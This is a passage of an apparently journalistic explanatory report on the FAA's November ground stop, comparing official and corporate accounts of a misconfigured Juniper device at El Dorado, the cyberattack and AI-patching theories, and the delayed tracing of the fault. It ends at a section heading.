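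There is also no public map of how FTI connects its sites, and the FAA has security reasons to withhold one. Such a map would show which routers El Dorado's copper line led to, and perhaps why five en route centers were unaffected. The settings the technician entered and the exact fiber fault are unknown.

A recording of the network traffic from that afternoon, if L3Harris has one, could show whether messages looped. A looping message usually carries the same identifying numbers each time it passes, while a device that keeps retrying normally sends messages with new numbers.

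## Was the cause a bad installation, incompatible equipment or a design flaw?

The cause was probably all three. A bad installation at El Dorado most likely started the flood, and a weakness in how new and old equipment worked together let it spread. L3Harris calls that weakness an incompatibility, while FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford calls it a design flaw. The more serious disagreement is over who should have found the weakness beforehand, and everyone who has offered an explanation has a stake in the answer.

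### The first explanations

The day after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the cause was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment," Hanson reported. Both explanations put the fault outside Duffy's department, which oversees the FAA, and neither covered the possibility that the network was designed in a way that let sound equipment or an ordinary mistake bring it down. L3Harris (2026) gave no cause in its statement the same day. It said it had finished more than 70 percent of the planned conversion from copper to fiber and was supporting the FAA's investigation.

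The FAA's preliminary findings of November 15 were more cautious. The agency said where the excess data came from and how fast it arrived, but it did not say who was at fault and was still looking for the root cause. It also stressed the age of the equipment that became unstable, which supports its case for money to replace that equipment.

Duffy made that case more directly on CNBC on November 16, when he blamed the old Cisco equipment. Burke reported that he described the new equipment as "the work I had done," so he was also defending his own program. After the ground stop, he nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

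### HPE and the word "router"

HPE had owned Juniper for 16 months, and its shares fell nearly 3 percent on November 17 as the FAA paused new installations, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Shares Fall Nearly 3%; FAA Pauses New Juniper Router Installations* (2026). The company's defense of its equipment became firmer over time. On November 16 it said the equipment was working as configured, "based on what we know and have been told by others." By December 1 it said the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail."

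HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, made the same argument on November 23, shortly before a quarterly earnings call. He told Burke that the network's operator installs, manages and monitors the devices, though he did not accuse L3Harris of a mistake. If a device works as configured, the obvious suspect is whoever configured it.

The claim that the device "worked as configured" rules out a broken part, but not a poor design or a risky factory setting. Neri did not say whether L3Harris had switched on the unneeded multicasting feature or the device came with it on.

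The rate of the connection attempts raises a similar question. Well-designed equipment often waits longer after each failure before trying again. A device that waits one second, then two, then four and so on makes six attempts in the first minute. The rate the FAA reported works out to 12,000 to 15,000 a minute. The El Dorado device may have been trying to reach a great many destinations, or it may have kept retrying without slowing down. If it was retrying, HPE's design could be partly at fault even if every setting worked as intended.

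Neri's objection to the word "router" has a technical basis, since a device that links two fixed points has little need to choose a path for each packet. *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers* (Burke and Narcisi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who made the same objection but described the device as one that converts copper to fiber. That description is less precise than Neri's, because changing the cable and changing the way data travels are separate jobs.

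Many network devices do both kinds of work, and multicasting is a common router function, so the officials' word is understandable. The name does little to establish the cause, since a flood of connection attempts does the same harm whatever the sending device is called. The name matters mainly for interpreting the companies' statements, because L3Harris's explanation depends on there being two types of router.

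### L3Harris blames an incompatibility

On November 30, the day before Bedford testified, L3Harris (2026) said the investigation had found "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers," which a recent copper-to-fiber upgrade had compounded. The company declined to tell Burke whether it counted the Juniper device as a router.

Blaming an incompatibility is convenient for a contractor, because two products can each work properly and still fail together. L3Harris added that the problem had escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification," implying that nobody could reasonably have found it sooner. The company has a large contract to protect, and Bedford has said the network it operates badly needs replacing, The Straits Times reported.

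L3Harris said it reached the finding jointly with the FAA and its hardware suppliers. But the FAA declined to comment on the statement, and HPE responded by repeating that its device had not failed. It is safer to treat the statement as L3Harris's position than as an agreed finding.

Burke wrote that the statement "directly contradicts" Neri. If L3Harris means the Juniper device, the statement does contradict him on whether the device is a router. But both companies could be right about the cause, because the Juniper device could have followed its settings exactly and sent messages that an older Cisco router could not handle.

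### What Bedford and Duffy told Congress

On December 1, Bedford told the House subcommittee that the forced setup on faulty fiber was "a bad installation and a bad configuration," and that its unexpected result suggested a design flaw. He said neither the FAA nor L3Harris noticed the flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time."

His inference is a good one. If one bad installation disrupts 17 en route centers, the network has a problem whether or not the technician also made an error.

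Bedford had an incentive to mention design, because a flaw in the existing network strengthens the case for a new one. The hearing was about the FAA's modernization program, for which the administration wants another $50.1 billion, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*. However, Bedford also admitted that the FAA had missed the flaw, which reflects badly on the agency. His account is the most useful so far because it gives specific events that investigators can check against work records and line tests. The FAA was still evaluating it when he testified, ABC News reported.

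The next day Duffy told senators, "This was our vendor's error." He blamed L3Harris for misconfiguring the router and monitoring the network poorly, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). When Senator Tammy Duckworth pressed him, he conceded that the FAA's oversight was "not to the level we should have."

Shortly after the testimony, the department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Blaming the vendor protects the department, but it supports Duffy's funding request less than his earlier remarks about old equipment did. If a contractor set up a new device badly, better supervision might have prevented the ground stop for far less money than a new network.

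### Which accounts can all be true

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the trigger, the conditions that let the flood spread and the responsibility for both are separated.

| Account | What started the flood | What let it spread or continue | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | Not stated; the device followed its settings, with an unneeded feature on | Not stated | Implies the installer |
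| L3Harris | Two incompatible types of router | A fiber upgrade made the incompatibility worse | Names no one |
| Bedford | A bad installation and configuration on faulty fiber | A design flaw | The FAA and L3Harris both missed the flaw |
| Duffy | A misconfigured router | Old Cisco equipment and poor monitoring | L3Harris, with too little FAA oversight |

One sequence of events fits nearly all of this. L3Harris gave the device settings that were harmless at most sites. At El Dorado, the faulty fiber and forced installation made it send far more messages than usual, and the older routers could not handle them. HPE could then say that the device had followed its settings, L3Harris that two types of router were incompatible, and Bedford that the network's design was flawed. Duffy could also say that the settings were wrong, since they were unsafe for that network.

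The accounts conflict over whether L3Harris should have known about the incompatibility. If it was too obscure for years of testing to reveal, "vendor's error" is harsh. If L3Harris skipped a test that would have exposed it, or knew of the risk and did not tell the FAA, its statement is misleading. Duffy raises both possibilities in his memo to the inspector general, citing potential misrepresentations about "pre-deployment testing and disclosure."

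Comparing the El Dorado device's settings with those of the other devices could help resolve this. If they were the same, the mistake was in the standard design, and the technician only exposed it. If the technician entered something different, Duffy's description is closer to the truth. The FAA disabled the function elsewhere, which suggests, but does not prove, that the devices shared the setting.

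Another company may also be involved in the fiber fault, because L3Harris leases its lines. Neither Bedford nor L3Harris has publicly identified a carrier. L3Harris would still have to explain why its technician did not detect the fault before going ahead.

### What 68 trouble-free installations show

The 68 installations that the government says went smoothly are good evidence against a simple defect. If the device caused a flood at one site in ten, the chance of 68 installations in a row without a flood would be less than one in a thousand.

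The record is much weaker evidence against a cause that requires a rare combination of conditions. If a flood needed three conditions, each independently present at one site in five, all three would occur together at one site in 125, and the chance of 68 installations without a flood would be about 58 percent. These rates are invented to illustrate how L3Harris could have had a clean record despite an unsafe design.

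The word "rare" is not very reassuring given the size of the full plan. It covers 3,648 routers, of which L3Harris had installed 400 and put 69 into operation, according to a Senate letter cited in EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The 69 are probably the El Dorado device and the 68 others. At a rate of one site in 125, all three conditions would be present at about 29 sites in the full plan. The first 68 may not have been typical, since L3Harris could have started with easier sites.

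Bedford said that 3,700 fiber conversions were complete and 1,500 remained, which agrees with L3Harris's figure of more than 70 percent. Only 69 of the Juniper devices were in operation, so nearly all of those conversions must have worked without one. Switching to fiber is therefore not enough to cause a flood alone, and the 68 other sites with the device suggest that adding it is not enough either. Both records favor Bedford's idea of a combination, and they are consistent with L3Harris's claim that the upgrade only compounded another problem.

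### What did Amarillo contribute?

Amarillo's role is the largest gap in the public explanations. The FAA named Amarillo alongside El Dorado in its preliminary findings, but L3Harris mentioned neither place on November 30. News reports of the two hearings quote Bedford and Duffy on El Dorado but not on Amarillo.

The Amarillo equipment was probably another Juniper device. The FAA said it had disabled the function on the "originating Juniper routers," in the plural, and Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* also attributed the ground stop to two. If so, the device was probably one of the 68 that had supposedly caused no problems, which would leave 67. It would also mean that a device could work for about three weeks after installation and then contribute to a flood.

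The most likely explanation is that El Dorado's traffic set off the Amarillo device. That would account for the timing, and a device with multicasting enabled might answer or repeat messages it received. It would not explain why the other 67 stayed quiet, unless the Amarillo device had different settings or a different connection to the network.

Alternatively, the Amarillo device may have been sending too many messages since October, and El Dorado may have pushed the total beyond what the older routers could handle. In that case, there was a warning sign on the network for weeks. Amarillo may also not have contributed at all. Its equipment may only have been trying to reconnect during the disruption, and engineers may have blocked it to be safe.

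Time-stamped records from the two sites should show which explanation is right, and the answer affects what needs fixing. If El Dorado triggered the problem at Amarillo, stricter installation checks will not fully protect the network, because devices that are already working could still amplify the next flood. If the Amarillo equipment had been malfunctioning since October, L3Harris would need to check the traffic from every device in service.

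Bedford's account of a faulty line and a forced installation does not explain Amarillo, where L3Harris had finished work weeks earlier. An incompatibility between new and old equipment could explain both sites. That favors L3Harris's version, although the company has not made this argument.

### Which company has to write new software?

L3Harris would not tell Burke which router manufacturer it had asked for a software modification. HPE has denied making the router, and Cisco has repeatedly declined to comment.

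By elimination, Cisco looks like the most likely recipient of the request. But manufacturers seldom write new software for routers as old as the Cisco ones on the FAA's network, so the request could concern a newer Cisco model or a third company's equipment. HPE's denial also covers only routers, and HPE insists that the El Dorado device is not one. Read literally, the denial would still be true if L3Harris had asked HPE to change the software on its circuit-to-packet device. HPE may not have intended that distinction. It could remove the doubt by saying that it had received no such request for any product.

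Which equipment gets the new software would show where L3Harris thinks the fault lies. An update to the Juniper device would probably stop it from sending so many messages, while an update to the older routers would more likely help them reject or survive a flood of messages from any source. Updating the routers would protect against more kinds of failure, but L3Harris might have to install the software on many aging machines.

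### Bedford's three elements

In his published remarks, Bedford does not identify the "three different elements." His description of the installation suggests they were the faulty fiber, the forced configuration and the backup copper line. L3Harris's statement also mentions three elements, two types of router and a fiber upgrade. The unnecessary multicasting feature could belong on either list.

The causes on the two lists would put very different numbers of sites at risk. Those on the first, faulty fiber and a forced installation, should be uncommon, and technicians can guard against them by testing the line and stopping when a device will not configure itself. Those on the second, two incompatible types of router and a new fiber line, could be present at hundreds of sites as the conversion continues. The second list is hard to accept as the full explanation because 68 installations caused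 no trouble, unless few of those sites connected to the older type of router.

### Is there a final report?

As of December 2, the FAA had not announced a final root-cause report. Bedford had expected an analysis in the week of November 16, but on November 23 the agency was still working on one with L3Harris. EconoTimes, citing the Washington Post, reported that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said investigators had reached no final determination. Duffy's December 2 memo called the department's internal investigation preliminary.

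The FAA ran its tests at an L3Harris laboratory in Florida. L3Harris knows the network and has the equipment to recreate the failure, but it is also the contractor with the most to lose from the result. A convincing report on the tests would include the settings, software versions and traffic records, so that engineers with no stake in the contract could repeat them.

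## Was it a cyberattack, or a side effect of patching flaws found by AI?

It was probably neither. Federal officials repeatedly said they had found no sign of an attack, and the work at El Dorado was a planned equipment replacement. But both suspicions were reasonable at the time, and the official statements about a cyberattack are not the findings of a finished investigation.

### Seven outages in a week

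The ground stop came two days after a global Microsoft outage and four days before the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of a classified network. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists the failures and the causes that each organization gave.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
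|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services | A server upgrade that failed because of a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| November 13 | FAA | Radar and radio links | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers, which ran late | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| November 16 | United Airlines | An internal system, which delayed departures | None reported |
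| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A "technical issue" |
| November 17 | NSA | A classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The list probably makes the week look stranger than it was. Few people would have noticed Marriott's sign-in trouble in an ordinary month, but after the first few failures, reporters and the public were watching for more.

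People also had reasons to suspect hackers. There had been so many cyberattacks in October that some called it "Black October" (Ma, 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*). Hackers had spoiled food by raising the temperature in freezers across Europe and at US military bases, and Iran had threatened cyberattacks in retaliation for the US war against it.

The fault also resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a target more requests than it can handle. CNN's sources compared the failure to such an attack carried out by the FAA on itself, according to *CNN* (2026), a summary of the broadcast by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

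### What officials said about a cyberattack

The first denial came by 4:53 p.m. on Friday, while the ground stop was still in force. Two law enforcement officials told CNN that preliminary reports indicated no cyberattack, Altman and Rogoway reported. The FAA did not yet know the cause, so the officials could only have meant that they had seen no signs of an attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more careful that night, saying that it "doesn't appear" to be an attack but that "there's nothing certain right now," according to Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*.

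The government had taken the possibility of a cyberattack seriously. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said on Saturday that the White House Situation Room had gone into action and that FBI agents were inside FAA facilities. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said officials feared an attack by another country and held a conference call with the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department. On Sunday he said the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had also taken part.

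Bedford made the firmest statement of the weekend on Saturday, when he said, "I think we've all concluded that it's not a cyber issue." Duffy also said that day that "it wasn't a foreign actor." On Sunday, Duffy left more room for doubt, telling ABC that there was "no indication that this was a hack" but that the government would tell the public if the FBI found something. Hanson noted that the FAA, in written answers that day, also reported no indication of a cyberattack and said the root cause was still under investigation.

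Over the next three days, more agencies gave similar answers. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said on Tuesday that "there's nothing we found that indicates" malicious activity in the ground stop (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

On Wednesday, November 18, FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia told a House committee that "at this point, there is no indication whatsoever" of malicious cyber activity in any of the recent incidents. He said the bureau's cyber teams had worked on the incidents "from day one" and would continue (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said that, "based on what we know today," the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends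 response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* reported that Mullin, who had been the most cautious on Friday night, now said flatly that the outages were unrelated and were not cyberattacks.

### Who had the router?

On Monday, November 16, CNN reported that the FBI had taken possession of the El Dorado router and other equipment. The FBI's Cyber Branch denied this the next day. It said its teams were giving technical assistance to the Transportation Department, the FAA and L3Harris, and that "the FBI has not taken possession of any equipment," according to Raw Story's *Confusion as FBI disputes startling claim surrounding nationwide groundings* (2026). The denial added to the suspicion, and one author asked on X, "So was it a hack or not?"

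CNN's sources may have misunderstood a real arrangement. Duffy said on Monday that the router was at an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, along with FAA staff and FBI agents. He said he had asked FBI Director Kash Patel for agents to make sure the work was "all being done right" (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA, FBI investigating router responsible for nationwide ground stop*). Duffy had told CBS the day before that the Amarillo router was there too.

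The difference matters because whoever holds the routers controls the evidence on them. If the FBI had seized them, it could have copied their memory and logs before anyone else touched them. Instead, the routers went to the contractor whose work was in question, with agents there to help. That makes the FBI closer to an adviser than an independent examiner, though it does not suggest that anyone tampered with the routers.

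### How much does "no indication" rule out?

The early statements relied mostly on what intelligence agencies had not seen. Duffy said the agencies had found no "chatter" and none of the "footprints" that normally accompany a cyberattack. Chatter usually means intercepted talk among hackers or foreign officials, and footprints are traces such as unfamiliar logins or malicious software. A careful attacker, or an insider acting alone, might produce no chatter.

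The value of such a search depends on how often it would catch a real attack. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of an attack at 10 percent. If they would spot signs of a real attack 80 percent of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If they would spot them only 30 percent of the time, it falls only to about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same statement can be stronger evidence after weeks of laboratory work than after one conference call. Bedford gave his firm conclusion on Saturday, and on Monday Duffy was still describing the router analysis in the future tense.

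Duffy also pointed out that the network recovered once engineers isolated the source, but isolating a device that a hacker controlled would have had the same effect.

The timing is better evidence against an outside attack, because the flood began shortly after a technician activated a new device that had already failed to install once, in October. An outside attacker would have had to strike at that moment by chance or know the work schedule. Two less remote possibilities are that the technician caused the flood on purpose or that someone had tampered with the device before it arrived. Duffy said officials did not think the technician had tried to sabotage the network. Engineers could check for tampering by comparing the device's software with the manufacturer's original, but officials have not said whether this was done.

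The behavior of the Amarillo router is the detail that best fits an attack. Duffy said the router, installed weeks earlier, started broadcasting data into the network at the same time as the one in El Dorado, Arkansas. Simultaneous broadcasts from two devices about 500 miles apart could suggest a common command, but traffic from El Dorado could also have set off the Amarillo router without any attacker. If Duffy's timing is right, the Amarillo router is also less likely to have been flooding the network since October.

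An attack is therefore unlikely, mainly because the installation explains so much of what happened without one. But none of these officials reported a completed forensic examination that ruled out an attack. Bedford and Duffy blamed the installation and the network in their December testimony. Their testimony is not an FBI finding, though it is consistent with the FBI having found nothing since.

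### How a rushed patch causes an outage

The second suspicion was that the outages were a side effect of patching software flaws found by AI. AI tools have become good at finding these flaws, and organizations have to patch them before attackers use them. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, called this the real cause of several of the November failures and expected many more like them.

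In October, security experts rushed to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used in nearly 70 percent of websites. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that AI had helped find the flaws. In the week of the outages, the startup Calif said it had used AI to help find a bug in Java, another widely used language. On November 17, US cyber authorities urged organizations to install the Java fix.

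Releasing a patch also puts everyone who has not installed it at greater risk. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Google reported in November that hackers were using large language models to do this. An organization that once took a month to test a patch may now think it has only days.

Careful engineers test a patch on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines, and wait before installing it on the rest. They keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it. Under time pressure they shorten or skip these steps, and several things can go wrong.

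A patch often closes a flaw by making a program refuse input it used to accept. Another program that sends that input for legitimate reasons may then stop working. Many patches also require a restart, which can expose older problems. For example, a server that has run for a year may depend on a setting that someone changed but never saved, and the change is lost when the server restarts.

Patching many machines at once raises the risk that at least one will fail. If each of 500 servers has a 1 percent chance of failing to restart (an invented figure), five will fail on average, and the chance that all 500 come back is less than 1 percent. If engineers patch the main system and its backup on the same night, both can fail for the same reason.

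### The NSA outage

The NSA outage is the one in the cluster that a senior official tied directly to security patching. Clayton told Fox News that after patching prompted by the PHP alert, some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and "that is what has happened at the NSA today." CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributed the same explanation to Clayton and multiple sources.

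In its own statement, the NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). This is compatible with the description of an urgent patch, since an agency can install one during maintenance it had already scheduled.

*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network was working again on the second day of the trouble, but the NSA still staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in put the heaviest load on the system. Matishak's source confirmed Clayton's account of the PHP patching, but it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. Good evidence therefore links the outage to patching, but AI's role in that patch remains plausible and unconfirmed.

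The evidence is weaker for the other companies. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents," so it denied that AI made the mistake. But it did not say what the original fix was for, and a flaw found by AI could still have prompted it. Microsoft had begun deploying the fix over the summer, so the defect went unnoticed for months, which is hard to blame on a last-minute rush. Apple's update could have had any purpose.

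### Was El Dorado a security patch?

None of the sources consulted ties the El Dorado work to a security patch. The FAA called it a routine replacement, part of a move away from obsolete copper lines that "has been going on for years," Wilkinson reported. The FAA was already planning for the end of its old circuits by 2015, long before the PHP alert. L3Harris first tried to install the device in October, so the job was not a sudden response to the week's events.

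L3Harris was also installing a new device on a new line, whereas a security patch changes the software on equipment that is already running. The device's software version is not public, so it may have arrived with a recent update, but nobody has suggested that an update caused the flood. PHP is also an unlikely cause. Some network equipment has administration pages written in PHP, but those pages do not normally handle the traffic passing through the device.

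Some officials blurred the distinction. At the November 18 hearing, Clayton, Mullin and Raia attributed the outages as a group to emerging AI capabilities, aging infrastructure, and more patching and upgrades. The last two causes fit the FAA's case if "upgrades" includes new equipment, but that does not mean AI was involved. Andersen had been more precise the day before, distinguishing "a bad patch" from "a modernization update gone awry", which describes the El Dorado failure.

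Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity professor at City St George's, University of London, told the Associated Press that much of today's digital infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services. Rajarajan was speaking about outages in general. This other possible link to AI does not fit the ground stop, because the excess traffic came from devices on the FAA's own private network.

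The FAA and NSA failures both began with planned work on a live system. Mullin said the administration would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. Such warnings might help an agency prepare for the next PHP alert, but they would not have covered a contractor replacing one device in Arkansas. They could still matter for the repair, because L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for new software, and installing it on the FAA's network will carry the usual risks of a patch.

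## Why did the fault take hours to find, and who was responsible for catching it?

L3Harris had the first duty to catch the fault because it was installing the El Dorado device and runs the operations center that watches the network. The FAA had a duty to check that L3Harris could do both jobs, and FAA leaders have since said the agency must do better. It is harder to establish why the search took so long because neither L3Harris nor the FAA has published a timeline of the search.

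### What it takes to trace a flood

Engineers first need to see how much traffic each site is sending, and what kind. Total traffic would have been little help on November 13, because the connection attempts probably carried so little data. An alarm that triggers when a main line is nearly full would not have gone off.

A count of connection attempts from each site is far more useful. A site that normally opens a few connections an hour stands out at once if it tries 200 times a second. Many routers can produce such counts, but somebody has to turn the feature on, collect the results in one place and set an alarm. Old routers may lack the processing power to count connections.

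Even a good list of senders can mislead engineers, because sites that lose their connections in the flood start sending requests to reopen them. The site where the flood began should start sending before the others, but engineers can see that order only if the devices' clocks agree. They can also trace the flood back from an overloaded router by finding the line on which most of the messages arrive, going to the router at the other end, and repeating this until they reach a single source site. If messages are looping, this process leads them back to a router they have already checked.

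In theory, engineers could find the fault faster by disconnecting parts of the network to see whether the trouble stops. If they halved the number of possible sites each time, they could find one bad site among FTI's 4,400 in at most 13 rounds. But the first round would disconnect 2,200 sites while planes were in the air. The method also fails if two sites are each sending enough traffic to overwhelm the network, because disconnecting the half that contains El Dorado doesn't stop the overload while Amarillo is still connected.

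Isolating the right site has risks too. Blocking El Dorado cuts off the radio channels it carries, and blocking Amarillo removes a radar, so controllers need other coverage first. Engineers also have to block every line out of the site, or the flood may continue over the backup line. Commands sent over the flooded network may not get through, so many network operators keep a separate connection for emergencies. Whether L3Harris had one at El Dorado is not public.

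### How the search went on November 13

The symptoms did not show that the fault was in Arkansas. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) cites some reports of a "rolling frequency outage" that affected different radio frequencies and facilities. When one frequency fails, a center can normally switch to backup radio equipment, which the FAA says seldom takes more than 60 seconds. Switching is the right response to a broken radio, but it does not fix a network fault. Facilities may have lost time treating the problem as a fault in their own equipment.

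*DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford asked for a conference call with airline chiefs within about half an hour of the stop. Chris Sununu, president of the trade group Airlines for America, said several more calls followed as officials learned more. This evidently took some hours, but Sununu did not say when El Dorado first came up.

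L3Harris eventually blocked both sites, and the network stabilized. The public accounts omit when L3Harris first noticed the flood, when it first suspected El Dorado, when it blocked each site, and how long the FAA then waited before lifting the stop. Hanson noted that L3Harris did not say in its November 30 statement how long the flood took to trace. The search therefore took at most the 4 hours and 45 minutes between the fault and the restart. If the FAA watched the network for an hour before letting planes leave, for example, the search took less than four hours.

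A list of the day's work might have shortened the search. The flood began shortly after the technician activated the device, so anyone in the operations center who asked what had just changed would have had a plausible cause within minutes. Perhaps nobody asked, or perhaps the list was long and a remote radio site seemed an unlikely source. Amarillo would not have been on the list, because L3Harris had finished work there about three weeks earlier.

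### Would faster detection have shortened the stop?

On November 18, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on a streaming program that L3Harris had not identified and isolated the problem quickly enough, Funk reported. "The monitoring of the network matters," Duffy said.

The basic claim is sound, because blocking the two sites sooner would have let the FAA restart departures sooner. FlightAware counted more than 5,000 cancellations after 7 p.m. on Friday. Airlines would have canceled some of those flights anyway, but a restart at 6 p.m. would probably have saved many of them and put more planes in place for Saturday. To avoid the ground stop altogether, L3Harris would have had to find and block the source within 24 minutes.

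It is unclear how much of the delay L3Harris could have avoided. Several hours is a long time to find a fault in a network that carries radar and radio calls. But the company's engineers were looking for a failure that neither L3Harris nor the FAA had foreseen, and they may have had to work through routers that the failure had already overloaded.

### Testing old and new equipment together

A laboratory test could have caught the problem before the device reached Arkansas. L3Harris says it spent years testing "various types of hardware and software installed in the network." It does not say whether it ever connected the new device to the oldest routers still in service, over a damaged fiber line, with a copper backup attached.

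Testing each product alone would probably not have caught the fault. Duffy told senators on December 2 that the equipment was not defective and blamed its configuration and its place in the network (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*).

A laboratory can't test every combination of devices, software and line conditions. In a hypothetical network, ten types of device would make 45 pairs, and testing each pair on four kinds of line (healthy, dead, intermittent and working in one direction only) would take 180 tests. Different software versions would multiply that number, so engineers could work for years and miss the combination at El Dorado. But the conversion program puts new devices next to old routers at site after site, so that pairing on an imperfect line was an obvious one to test.

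HPE, the maker of the El Dorado device, said on December 1 that it had received no request to update its software, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). That makes it more likely that the software change L3Harris has requested is for another company's router.

### The faulty fiber and the decision to go ahead

Bedford testified that the technician did not realize the primary fiber line had a fault. Standard tests for a fault include measuring how much light reaches the far end, timing the reflections of a light pulse to locate a break or sharp bend, and sending test data to count the errors.

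A short test can miss an intermittent fault. If a line dropped out for one second every ten minutes, a five-minute test would miss the fault about half the time, while an eight-hour test would catch it 48 times.

After the failed attempt on October 21, L3Harris had a reason to test the line thoroughly and three weeks to do it. Chappell's account of Bedford's testimony does not establish whether the company did. If it did, the fault may have been intermittent or may have developed later. L3Harris's statement mentioned the fiber upgrade but not a fault in the line.

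A rule to abandon a failing installation seems to be the simplest safeguard. Procedures for risky network changes often list the results that should make a technician stop, undo the work and call for help. The October attempt failed without any reported disruption, so stopping was apparently safe, but in November the technician forced the change through.

Neither Bedford nor L3Harris has said whether the company had such a rule, whether the technician broke it or whether a supervisor approved. Ignoring a clear instruction to stop would be the technician's mistake, but the failure would be mostly his employer's if he had no such instruction and had got difficult devices working this way before.

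### Why on a Friday afternoon?

L3Harris advertises that it moves traffic to new lines during quiet periods. The flood began at about 2:30 p.m. Arkansas time on a Friday, when thousands of planes were in the air.

L3Harris may have treated the installation and the switchover as separate jobs. Its method keeps the old line working while technicians set up the new one, so the company may have considered the setup safe at any hour. Neither L3Harris nor the FAA has explained who chose the installation time or whether the FAA approved it.

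Working at night would have limited the harm, though it would not have prevented the flood. If the same fault had begun at 1 a.m. Eastern time and lasted as long, it would have ended at about 5:45 a.m., before most of the day's departures. But fewer engineers might have been available at night to trace it.

### Live monitoring and a way back

Round-the-clock monitoring catches a fault only if it checks for the right symptoms. Checking that a device was on and that its lines worked would not have revealed the fault at El Dorado, where the device was on but sending far too much data.

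Duffy told senators that L3Harris's monitoring equipment was wholly insufficient and that the FAA's monitoring also needed to improve, according to Reuters' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris has promised to invest in "enhanced monitoring, detection and resolution of technical issues." By doing so, the company accepts that it can do better, but not that its monitoring fell short of what the FAA had paid for. Which alarms went off that afternoon, and when, is not public.

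If the Amarillo router had been malfunctioning since October, L3Harris's monitoring missed that too, although Duffy's account suggests the trouble there started only on November 13.

A tested rollback procedure would have let the technician undo the change as soon as it went wrong. Some network equipment, including many Juniper routers, can restore its old settings automatically unless the technician confirms the new ones within a set time, often ten minutes. That protection might have ended the El Dorado flood by about 3:40 p.m., before the FAA ordered the stop. But because the damage was elsewhere, the technician might well have seen nothing wrong at his end and confirmed the settings.

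L3Harris still had the old copper line connected, so it was physically possible to switch El Dorado back to it. According to Bedford, though, the cascade happened on that same line. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked the site, which suggests that nobody had undone the installation by then or that undoing it had not worked. It is not known whether L3Harris had rehearsed switching back.

### Who was supposed to be watching L3Harris?

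Because the FAA buys a service instead of running the network itself, it depends on L3Harris to know what is happening inside the equipment.

At the December 2 hearing, Duffy said there should have been "far better oversight" but that L3Harris should also "do the work that we've asked them to do." ABC News reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was not satisfied. She said the department needed to supervise contractors "every step of the way" as part of change management, the practice of reviewing and controlling changes to a working system. She said the department should fire the contractor or modify the contract if nobody was inspecting the work.

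Duffy answered that it had been "hard to get people with those skill sets," but said this was not an excuse. If the FAA lacks people who can judge the work, it cannot easily tell whether L3Harris's testing and monitoring are good enough.

Duckworth's standard, taken literally, would require an FAA engineer at each of the roughly 1,500 remaining fiber conversions. A less demanding version would require FAA approval only after an installation had failed once. At a hypothetical failure rate of one in 20, FAA engineers would review about 75 cases. El Dorado would have qualified for review on October 21.

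The FAA has had trouble with contractors before. "Poor contractor oversight has been a problem at the FAA," Matthew Hampton told Funk. Hampton was the department's assistant inspector general for aviation in 2009, when a technician from the same contractor, then called Harris, misconfigured a router and disrupted flights.

Bedford has gone furthest in accepting blame. "I am the chief accountability officer," he said on November 18. "I take full responsibility for it." He asked critics to leave Duffy alone. Two days earlier, President Trump had said he did not "take any responsibility" for the ground stop, Inquisitr reported. Bedford promised House members "better surveillance on our contractor," according to Chappell, but he also said of the aging air traffic system, "It's all of our fault." He has not said which FAA office, if any, should have reviewed the El Dorado job before it went ahead.

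L3Harris has not publicly accepted blame. Duffy was the only witness at the December 2 hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Preventing the Next Ground Stop* page, so senators could not question the company there about his claims.

### The dispute over the logs

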